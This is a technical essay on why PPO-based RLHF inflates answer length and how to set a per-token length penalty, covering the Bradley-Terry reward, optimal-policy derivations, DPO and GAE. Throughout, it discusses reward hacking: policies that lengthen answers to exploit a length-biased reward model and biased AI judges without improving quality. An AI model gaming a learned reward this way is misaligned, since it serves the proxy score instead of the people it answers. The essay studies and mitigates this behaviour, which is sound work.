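# Per-token length penalties and the choice of their coefficient in PPO-based RLHF

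## Why training on a learned reward makes answers longer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's preferences. Developers collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with that predictor. Answers also tend to grow longer, often with little gain in quality. One remedy is a per-token length penalty, which subtracts a small fixed amount from the score for each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the answer. The amount must be large enough to stop answers from growing, but not so large that the model scores better by being brief than by being useful. To choose it sensibly, developers need some idea of where the extra length comes from.

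### From preference pairs to a reward

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers to get a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which can answer questions tolerably. They then collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, two answers, and a label marking the answer that a person, or a stand-in for a person, preferred.

A reward model turns these labels into a score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, R(x, y), for an answer y. It learns through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

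P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)] = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded preferences. That probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the reward model can produce this difference from any feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Length is one such feature, and it is easy to learn. Suppose the longer answer wins in a share p of the pairs and the reward model can see only which answer is longer. The best fit would then score the longer answer higher by ln(p/(1 − p)). This is zero at p = 0.5 and about 0.41 at p = 0.6, so even a modest preference for longer answers in the data would lead the model to reward length.

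In the last stage the policy, meaning the language model under training, begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers to prompts and receives a reward for each. The objective is to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

where π is the policy and the KL divergence measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. The KL coefficient β sets the price of that drift. Developers include the term because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, showed the problem with a large "gold" reward model in the place of human judgment. They fitted smaller reward models to its labels and trained policies against those. With most of the standard methods, the smaller models' scores went on climbing while the gold scores failed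 to follow.

Most of the work on length penalties from 2023 and 2024 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximize the reward. The reward arrives once, at the final token. A separate network, the value function, estimates along the way how much reward the answer will earn, and the difference between the outcome and this estimate (the advantage) determines whether an update makes a token more or less probable. PPO also clips the update, so that pushing a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value brings no further benefit. None of these steps refers to length, but if long answers regularly earn more reward than the value function estimated, the tokens that prolong an answer become more probable and the token that ends it becomes less probable.

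### How much longer, and how much of the reward is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect in three settings, and their runs recur in most later discussions of length penalties. They used Llama-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it with LoRA, a technique that updates small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Their standard runs set β to 0.04. The settings differ mainly in where the preferences come from:

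- WebGPT holds long-form answers to general questions, with labels from human annotators.
- Stack holds technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes.
- RLCD holds assistant dialogues with synthetic preferences: a model wrote both answers, with instructions that steered one of them toward being unhelpful.

| Singhal and colleagues, standard PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
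| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length within a batch | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per answer, after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT and grew by about 60% on RLCD. The smaller growth on Stack probably understates how strongly training favors longer answers, since sampling was limited to 256 tokens and the average length after training was right at that limit.

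Singhal and colleagues computed the correlation by sampling eight answers to each prompt, correlating reward with length within each set of eight, and averaging over prompts. Because all eight answers respond to the same prompt, the correlation cannot come from some prompts calling for answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. It is also surprisingly large compared with the first row of the table. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores have a 0.72 correlation with length, even though always guessing that people prefer the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time.

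*A Long Way to Go* argues that reward models favor longer answers because they learn little else from the preference data. It tracked the gap between the scores of the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. The pairs that the model separated confidently and correctly were largely those in which people preferred the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Balancing the pairs by length had mixed results. On WebGPT, it eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

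*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) reports the same dependence in a reward model trained on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The model identified the preferred answer in 86.8% of test pairs where that answer was the longer one, but in only 39.3% of pairs where it was the shorter one, which is below chance.

A small side experiment by Singhal and colleagues indicates that the reward causes answers to grow longer, although earlier work had largely treated the growth as an artifact of PPO. They trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless. PPO against that reward did not lengthen answers.

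PPO raised the average reward in all three settings, and the last row of the table estimates how much of that gain would remain if answers had stayed the same length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward of SFT and PPO answers within each bucket, and averaged the differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. On WebGPT, the total reward gain was 0.82 and the gain at equal length was 0.02. The figures were 0.94 and 0.25 on RLCD, and 0.89 and 0.48 on Stack. More of the gain remained on Stack partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to raise the reward by making them longer.

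I would not lean on the exact percentages.

On WebGPT and Stack, the SFT and PPO answers barely overlap in length, so the comparison rests on few shared buckets. The measure also tracks reward rather than quality, and it attributes any improvement that needs more words to length. Two of the sample answers show why that matters. Asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO model gave a longer answer that strayed into medication and lifestyle changes and was no better. Asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the SFT model picked paper and plastic cups. The PPO model's answer was also longer, but it correctly picked iron and aluminum nails before going through the wrong options at length.

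### Judges with the same bias

Researchers usually test whether answers have improved by having another language model compare them in pairs, then reporting a win rate. In the evaluation by Singhal and colleagues, standard PPO's answers beat the SFT model's in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack, and in 63% on RLCD. But PPO runs that reward only length come close to the same win rates, which is a reason to examine the AI judges more closely.

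*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measures and corrects for the effect of answer length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own answers is 50% by definition. Changing only the prompt to ask for concise answers lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with separate terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. After correction, the win rates for the same three prompts are between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also agrees better with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from human votes (a rank correlation of 0.98, up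 from 0.94), so the correction does not seem to discard much information about real quality.

Some newer AI judges still favor longer text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. When all summaries had the same length budget, the share dropped to about 57%. Some of the longer summaries in the original comparison may have won because their content was fuller.

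*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated the two more cleanly by pairing answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Win rates from different judges are therefore hard to compare when answer lengths differ. Human raters also favor longer responses; *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken-dialogue systems, puts this bias at 12.9% for people and 17.3% for AI judges.

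A single win rate is therefore a poor way to compare training methods. If one method scores 60 with answers of 260 tokens and another scores 56 with answers of 220, the judge's preference for longer answers may explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues proposed comparing score-length frontiers instead. For each method, they trained many policies with different hyperparameters, plotted each policy's evaluation score against its average answer length, and kept the best score at each length. A method is better if its frontier is higher at the same length.

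Their score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / (number of prompts), with wins and losses counted against the SFT model. A score of 60 means that wins exceeded losses by a tenth of the prompts, so the score is not a percentage.

The frontier takes the best of many runs, so a method with more runs has more chances at a lucky result. A fair comparison therefore needs similar tuning budgets as well as similar lengths. Two policies with the same average length can still distribute their words quite differently across prompts.

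### Newer reward models and the choice of prompts

Length bias is still a problem, although reward models have improved since the Llama-7B results. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several reward models designed to ignore length, using PPO on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) call length inflation a persistent flaw and report it for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO. GRPO is a relative of PPO that drops the value function and scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

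*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO runs with the same reward model but different training prompts. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, and used no KL term, so nothing in the objective held the policy near its starting point. The median answer on AlpacaEval was 400 tokens long after training on competition mathematics, 528 after questions from many academic subjects, 665 after an even mix of mathematics and chat, and 729 after chat prompts alone. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, every run stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, near the base model's 466.

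The chat run's median answer on AlpacaEval was 729 tokens, only 9% longer than the base model's 668. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding requests, the median rose from 613 to 970 tokens, but the mean fell from 1,444 to 1,062 because a quarter of the base model's answers had run on until they hit the token limit. The base model is an awkward baseline for length because it often fails to stop. Comparing the two training runs avoids this problem, and the chat run's answers are 82% longer than those of the mathematics run, which used an identical reward model.

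The extra length did not account for most of the measured improvement. Under Arena-Hard's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the chat run's win rate fell only from 79.4% to 77.0%. A penalty strong enough to undo all of the growth in length could therefore make answers worse, and a coefficient tuned on mathematics prompts may be very wrong for chat.

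## What a per-token charge changes in the training objective

The simplest length penalty is a linear charge. It replaces the reward R(x, y) with

R(x, y) − α|y|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and the length coefficient α is the reward that each token costs. *ODIN* uses this form and treats α as a constant to tune. The charge starts at the first token, so even a 40-token answer loses 40α. Between two answers to the same prompt, only the difference in length counts.

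The Bradley-Terry formula converts the length penalty into a preference probability. With α = 0.01, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another must score one point higher to earn the same reward after the penalty, and a one-point gap corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the longer answer. With α = 0.001, the required gap is a tenth of a point, or a 52.5% chance. This conversion works only for the reward model's raw scores. In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues subtracted a running mean from each score and divided by a running standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.5, every gap in reward doubles, so with α = 0.01 the longer answer needs a raw score only half a point higher. A published value of α is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward it was used with.

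### A second formula for the same charge

Singhal and colleagues wrote their own length penalty differently:

R + (1 − len/N)σ

Here len is the answer's length, N is a length they did not want answers to exceed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of reward within a batch (not the logistic function of the same name). Multiplying out gives

R + σ − (σ/N) · len

which is a linear charge with α = σ/N, plus a bonus of σ. The added term is positive below N and negative above it, so the formula looks like a reward for staying under a limit. But every answer in the batch receives the same bonus, and nothing special happens at N. With σ = 1 and N = 200, the 50th token costs 0.005 and so does the 250th.

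Tying α to σ has the clear advantage that rescaling the reward also rescales the charge. *ODIN* objects that the standard deviation of reward measures how much rewards vary, while removing the correlation with length requires knowing how much of that variation follows length. The charge that removes a linear relationship is the slope of the regression line, ρσ/τ, where ρ is the correlation of reward with length and τ is the standard deviation of length. This equals σ/N only when N = τ/ρ. With the correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT and an assumed τ of 50 tokens, N would have to be about 69, well below the SFT model's average answer of 100 tokens. Setting N to a more natural limit of 200 would cancel only about a third of the slope.

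### The optimal policy

With a KL term in the objective, the best possible policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to one and maximize

Σ π(y) [R(y) − α|y|] − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_SFT(y)]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation for any reward, and the charge can go through it as part of the reward. Attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

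R(y) − α|y| − β(ln[π(y)/π_SFT(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate, but it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_SFT(y₁)/π_SFT(y₂) · exp((R₁ − R₂)/β) · exp(−α(|y₁| − |y₂|)/β)

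The charge affects the optimal policy only through the last factor, which multiplies an answer's weight by exp(−α/β) for each extra token. The bonus σ from the second formula cancels along with Z(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

The penalty's effect depends on α/β, so the same α can have a small effect in one run and a very large one in another. When β = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, an extra 100 tokens multiply an answer's weight by exp(−1), or about 0.37. Raising α to 0.001 changes the factor to exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The table gives this factor at other settings, excluding any reward the extra tokens earn.

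| | α = 0.0001 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| β = 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

Halving both β and α keeps the factor per token the same but doubles the effect of the reward, which is also divided by β. This weakens the length penalty relative to the reward, so a developer who halves β should not always halve α too. The ratio α/β measures the penalty relative to the SFT model's preferences among answers. Whether a longer answer's added reward outweighs its added penalty depends on the size of α relative to the reward.

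Differentiating the formula shows that a small increase in α shortens the optimal policy's average answer to a prompt by that increase times Var(|y|)/β, where Var(|y|) is the variance of the policy's answer lengths for that prompt. If those lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and β is 0.04, raising α by 0.0001 removes about 6 tokens. At β = 0.01, it removes about 25. The effect is largest for prompts whose answers vary widely in length and very small for prompts whose answers are all about ten tokens long.

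Some training runs periodically replace the SFT model in the KL term with the current policy, which changes the effective β without changing its setting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this, each trained to its optimum, lead to the same policy as one round with β/k. Four rounds at β = 0.04 would then reduce the factor for 100 tokens from 0.78 to 0.37. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β gave matching reward model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

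### The same objective without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and their coauthors derived it by solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective with the linear charge and took the same step:

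R(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + α|y| + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) cancels again in the difference between the rewards of the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, and the loss for one pair becomes

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_SFT(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_SFT(y_l)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

with σ once more the logistic function. The plus sign before α looks wrong at first, since it seems to favor pairs in which the longer answer won. In fact it gives those pairs a head start. The extra length already accounts for part of the preference, which leaves less for the policy to learn from the pair.

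With α = 0.01 and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the expression in parentheses is 1 at the start of training, because the policy equals the SFT model and both logarithms are zero. The pair's gradient has a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer were 100 tokens shorter, the weight would be 0.73, so a preference for the shorter answer counts 2.7 times as much as a preference for the longer one.

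Park and colleagues tested this loss on the open model Pythia 2.8B, using preference data for dialogue and summaries. The penalized models' answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's, whereas ordinary DPO's were about twice as long as those in the preference data. This result supports the objective, but it is weak evidence about PPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and never scores the policy's new answers during training, so it avoids some of the ways a per-token penalty can fail in PPO.

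### The break-even coefficient

So far the extra tokens have earned nothing, but a reward model that favors longer answers pays for them. Suppose that the reward is roughly a part unrelated to length plus s|y|, where s is the reward model's slope, the average reward for one more token. An extra token then multiplies an answer's weight by

exp((s − α)/β)

The net incentive toward length is (s − α)/β, so training favors longer answers when α is below s and shorter ones when α is above it. The break-even coefficient is α = s, where added length no longer increases the net reward on average. This value does not depend on β, which only controls how strongly the policy responds to the difference between s and α.

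The results of Singhal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of s. The total reward gain minus the gain at equal length is the part that came with longer answers, and dividing that part by the number of added tokens gives a reward per token.

| Estimated from standard PPO runs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain that came with longer answers | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Tokens added to the average answer | 130 | 54 | 35 |
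| Reward per added token | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.020 |

These numbers have the same weaknesses as the equal-length comparison. They also don't show that length bias is three times as bad on RLCD as on WebGPT, because each setting has its own reward model with its own scale. But they do give an order of magnitude for the reward for length. In the earlier example, an α of 0.001 at β = 0.01 seemed severe, with a factor of 0.00005 for 100 tokens. Against a slope of 0.006, it would cancel only a sixth of the reward for length, and the optimal policy would still favor much longer answers.

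The optimal policy is a poor predictor of where a run ends, though. With s = 0.006, β = 0.04 (the setting in those runs), and no charge, 100 extra tokens would multiply an answer's weight by more than three million, but WebGPT answers grew by 130 tokens on average. Presumably the slope flattens for longer answers and training stops well before the optimum. The sign of s − α is more reliable than the size of the predicted effect, so the break-even coefficient is a more useful starting point than a target for α/β.

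Even a perfect estimate of s would not give the best α, because a per-token penalty equal to s also cancels whatever part of the slope reflects real quality.

### Why one coefficient cannot suit every prompt

The slope s is an average over prompts that need answers of different lengths. A request for a capital city needs a few tokens, while a request to compare two mortgages may need several hundred. Suppose an extra token adds 0.002 to the reward on one prompt and 0.010 on another, and a developer sets α to the average, 0.006. With β = 0.04, each extra token changes the log of an answer's weight by −0.1 on the first prompt and +0.1 on the second. Fifty extra tokens therefore multiply the weight by 0.007 on the first and by 148 on the second. The average length across both prompts might barely change, so a developer who tracked only that average would think the penalty had worked.

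The slope s also changes with length. The tokens that take an answer from 20 to 60 tokens may contain the answer itself, while those that take it from 300 to 340 may repeat it. A per-token penalty can hold answers at a moderate length only if the slope falls in this way as they get longer. If the reward rose in a straight line, s − α would have the same sign at every length, so answers would keep growing or keep shrinking until the SFT model's probabilities or the token limit stopped them. Moving α from just below s to just above it would switch them from growing to shrinking.

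If the reward flattens as a response gets longer, a per-token penalty α sets a length beyond which extra tokens lower the objective. Suppose that length contributes c · ln|y| to the reward, so that the next token adds about c/|y|. This gain falls to α at a length of c/α. With c = 1, that length is 200 tokens for α = 0.005 and 100 tokens for α = 0.01. For a prompt with c = 0.3, it is only 60 tokens at α = 0.005. The SFT model's probabilities shift these lengths somewhat. A single α therefore produces a different stopping length for each prompt. That may be desirable if c is larger for questions that deserve longer answers, but differences in c could just as well reflect accidents in the preference data.

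Finally, the slope changes during training, because the policy writes different answers as it learns and the covariance of their reward with their length shifts. *ODIN* gives this as its reason for not computing α from a formula. A coefficient set at break-even for the SFT model's answers may be too small or too large a few hundred updates later.

Park and colleagues compared answer length with a DPO model's implicit reward, β ln[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)]. The correlation was weak or absent on the preference data, but on answers that the trained policies wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward (correlations of about 0.55 to 0.68). An estimate of the break-even coefficient from the preference data would therefore have been close to zero. A separately trained reward model may behave differently, but this result is a strong reason to choose α using the slope of reward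 against length on answers like those the policy is currently writing.

### A change of goal, unlike potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a well-known way to add rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards along the way so that it learns faster. They proved that the extra rewards are safe if each one has the form

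γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step, s′ the state after it, γ the discount on future reward, and Φ any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The risk with other rewards is practical. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, recalls an experiment of 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal and did not penalize riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

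A per-token charge is easy to confuse with potential-based shaping because the two look so similar. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a sequence of steps in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. RLHF typically does not discount, so γ = 1 and the shaping reward at each step is the change in the potential Φ(s). If Φ(s) is −α times the number of tokens written, each new token lowers the potential by α, and the shaping reward is −α per token, the same as the linear charge.

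The difference lies in what happens at the end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. All the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total reward changes by

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The final potential Φ(s_N) can affect the choice of policy because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends, whereas the starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. Grześ gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the worse state. He therefore sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

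For a language model, this rule would require the last token to offset the penalties on the earlier ones. In a 200-token answer with α = 0.005, the first 199 tokens would receive penalties totaling 0.995, and the last would receive a reward of 0.995 as the potential returns to zero. The sum is zero for an answer of any length, so the optimal policy stays the same. This also holds with the KL term, because shaping adds at most a prompt-dependent constant, which cancels when the policy is normalized by Z(x). A linear penalty has no offsetting reward at the end, so it adds −α|y| to the total, an amount that depends on the answer's length.

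The final potential need not be zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that whatever remains at the end not depend on the agent's actions. If every answer had to be 200 tokens long, a linear charge would subtract the same amount from all of them and leave the optimum unchanged. The charge affects the optimum only because the policy chooses when to stop.

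The per-token penalty is meant to change the optimal policy, because the old optimum favored answers that were too long. This makes a poorly chosen α different from a poorly chosen potential in reward shaping, which can slow learning but still leads to the original optimum with enough training. If α is too high, more training moves the policy closer to an optimum at which answers are too short.

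## How the charge enters the PPO update

The optimal policy depends only on each answer's total reward, so it doesn't change if the same total length penalty is spread across the tokens or applied all at once at the end. PPO works toward that policy by making individual tokens more or less probable, and the placement of the penalty can affect which tokens it discourages.

### One step on one answer

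Suppose the policy writes an answer of T tokens, the last of which is the end token. The reward model gives the finished answer one score, R. PPO needs a reward for each token, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual arrangement. The score goes to the last token alone, while every token pays for its own drift from the SFT model:

r_t = −β ln[π(token t)/π_SFT(token t)], plus R when t = T

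The KL terms are negative on average and a longer answer has more of them, so an ordinary PPO run already has some per-token penalty even without α.

The value function then estimates, before each token, how much reward is still to come. Call this estimate V_t, and set it to zero once the answer has ended. PPO compares neighboring estimates:

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

A token that improves the prospects of the answer raises the next estimate, which makes δ_t positive. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds the later differences with shrinking weights. Without discounting, the advantage of token t is

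A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t)δ_T

Here λ is the GAE parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, all the value estimates except V_t cancel, which leaves the reward that followed minus the expected reward. That estimate is unbiased but noisy. A lower λ reduces the noise by relying more on the value function, and it adds bias only if the value function is wrong. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) uses λ = 0.95 and no discounting, which are common settings.

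### On every token or all at the end

The program can apply a linear charge either by subtracting α from every r_t or by subtracting αT from the last one. With an exact value function, both methods give the same advantages.

Before token t, the policy has already written t − 1 tokens. If the charge falls on each token, those tokens have already paid, and the value function counts only the charges still to come. If the whole charge waits until the end, the value function must also count what the earlier tokens owe, so

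V_t(end) = V_t(each) − α(t − 1)

For any token but the last, the end version has no charge in r_t, but its value estimates fall by an extra α from one token to the next:

δ_t(end) = r_t + [V_{t+1}(each) − αt] − [V_t(each) − α(t − 1)] = r_t − α + V_{t+1}(each) − V_t(each) = δ_t(each)

At the last token, the end version subtracts αT, but its value estimate already includes α(T − 1) of that charge, so the difference is again α. Every δ_t is therefore the same in both versions, and so are the advantages at any λ. Schulman and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves advantages unchanged. Moving the charge from the end to the individual tokens is a case of such shaping, because it subtracts α at every token and adds the total, αT, back at the last one.

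### When the value function is wrong

A value function is least accurate early in training, and one that started as a copy of the reward model contains no information about a charge that the developer added afterward. The table shows the charge's contribution to the advantage of several tokens in this extreme case, where the value function does not account for the charge at all. It assumes a 200-token answer, α = 0.005 and λ = 0.95.

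| Token | α charged on each token | αT charged on the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.100 | −0.00004 |
| 100th | −0.099 | −0.006 |
| 150th | −0.093 | −0.077 |
| 190th | −0.043 | −0.599 |
| 200th (end token) | −0.005 | −1.000 |

A signal at the end of an answer reaches a token 100 places earlier at 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its strength. If the answer is long because it opened by promising ten examples, a length penalty applied at the end would do almost nothing to discourage that opening.

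When the whole length penalty is charged at the end of an answer, it falls most heavily on the end token, the one token that stops the answer from getting longer. Ending at 200 tokens contributes −1.000 to the advantage of that choice. Writing 20 more tokens before ending raises the total charge to 1.1, but only 0.95²⁰ of it, or about 0.39, reaches the choice to continue, so the comparison favors continuing. If α = 0.005 is charged on each token instead, ending contributes −0.005 and continuing for 20 tokens contributes −0.066, so the comparison favors ending.

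This wrong-way incentive should weaken as the value function learns to predict the charge. But the value function may learn slowly, because many implementations also use λ = 0.95 to compute its training targets. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, point out that a reward at the end then reaches those targets with the same decay. To fix this, they train the value function with λ = 1 and keep a lower λ for the policy.

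Another remedy is to raise λ with the length of the answer. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses λ = 1 − 1/(kT), where k is a constant, which keeps the end reward's weight at the first token near exp(−1/k) for any length. With k = 0.4, the preferred value, a 200-token answer gets λ = 0.9875, and a signal from the end reaches a token 100 positions earlier at 28% of its strength. In the paper's experiments, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training set fastest, but validation performance declined markedly. Training with λ = 1 avoided this decline but was slower.

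Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length Value Model* for charging each token and giving length its own value function. PPO would compute separate advantages for quality and length, then add them with a chosen weight. The value function for quality would not need retraining when that weight changed. The argument is sensible, but they leave reinforcement learning runs to future work.

The best evidence that placement matters in practice comes from a reward with the opposite sign. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by how much more probable they were under the SFT model than under the pretrained model. This reward is a sum of logarithms, one for each token. When they gave each token its own term, almost every token received a non-negative reward, the end token's reward did not stand out, and answers kept getting longer while their quality fell.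 Giving the whole sum at the end token stopped the growth.

Both versions used λ = 0.95 and no discounting, so any given answer earned the same total reward in each. The optimal policy was therefore also the same, and the difference must have come from training. A small reward on each token made continuing attractive at every step, and the value function evidently failed to correct for this. A per-token charge should discourage continuing just as immediately, which makes it a more dependable way to shorten answers but also a riskier one when α is too high.

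### PPO's own effect on length

With λ below 1, PPO can change the length of answers even when the reward ignores length. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derived the effect for a reward that arrives only at the end. The last difference, δ_T = R − V_T, enters the advantage of every earlier token with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. For a long answer, these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95. If PPO averages its loss over the T tokens of the answer, the average advantage is roughly

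20(R − V_T)/T

plus an error from the other value estimates. With R − V_T = 1, this is 0.20 for a 100-token answer and 0.05 for a 400-token one. With R − V_T = −1, the shorter answer gets −0.20 and the longer one −0.05. PPO therefore favors shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. At λ = 1 the main term no longer depends on length, but errors in the value function can add noise that grows with it.

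The argument requires R − V_T to have the same sign as the reward, meaning that the value function's estimates still lag behind the rewards the policy receives. With an exact value function, R − V_T averages to zero and the effect disappears. The derivation also compares losses between answers, which suggests the direction of the update but does not determine it.

Their experiments support the prediction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5 regardless of length. Answers still grew longer as the loss fell. In another run, they trained the same model on eight mathematics problems with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and no length penalty. Its average answer across four benchmarks shrank from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. They picked the checkpoint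 partly for its short answers, which exaggerates the drop in length.

These were rule-based rewards with a meaningful zero. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only differences between scores. In the runs by Singhal and colleagues, the SFT model's average score was −0.45 on WebGPT and 4.4 on RLCD. RLCD answers grew by about 60%, though they should have become shorter if the sign of the score controlled length. Evidently, either the reward for length outweighed the effect of the sign, or the value function had already learned the offset.

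A length charge applied at the end of an answer can turn a positive final reward negative, and PPO's own effect then favors longer answers, as in the example of the 200-token answer. The constant bonus σ in Singhal and colleagues' formula cancels from the optimal policy, but it can still influence training while the value function is inaccurate.

Fatemi and colleagues advise against a per-token penalty for reasoning problems. They expect a model to learn to avoid the penalty by stopping early before it learns to solve the problem, and they doubt that one value of α could suit problems that need answers of different lengths. They recommend relying on λ below 1 instead, although that gives developers no direct control over the size of the per-token penalty.

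### How normalization changes α

PPO implementations commonly rescale rewards for stability, so the effective charge per token may differ from the α in the settings file. Suppose that reward model scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and α is 0.005. If the program divides the scores by 0.5 and then subtracts the charge, each token lowers the reward by 0.0025 points on the reward model's original scale. If it subtracts the charge first, each token lowers the reward by the full 0.005 points, and the division then doubles both the score and the charge relative to the KL term. A break-even coefficient estimated from raw scores would therefore be about right if the program subtracts first, but only half the α needed if it divides first.

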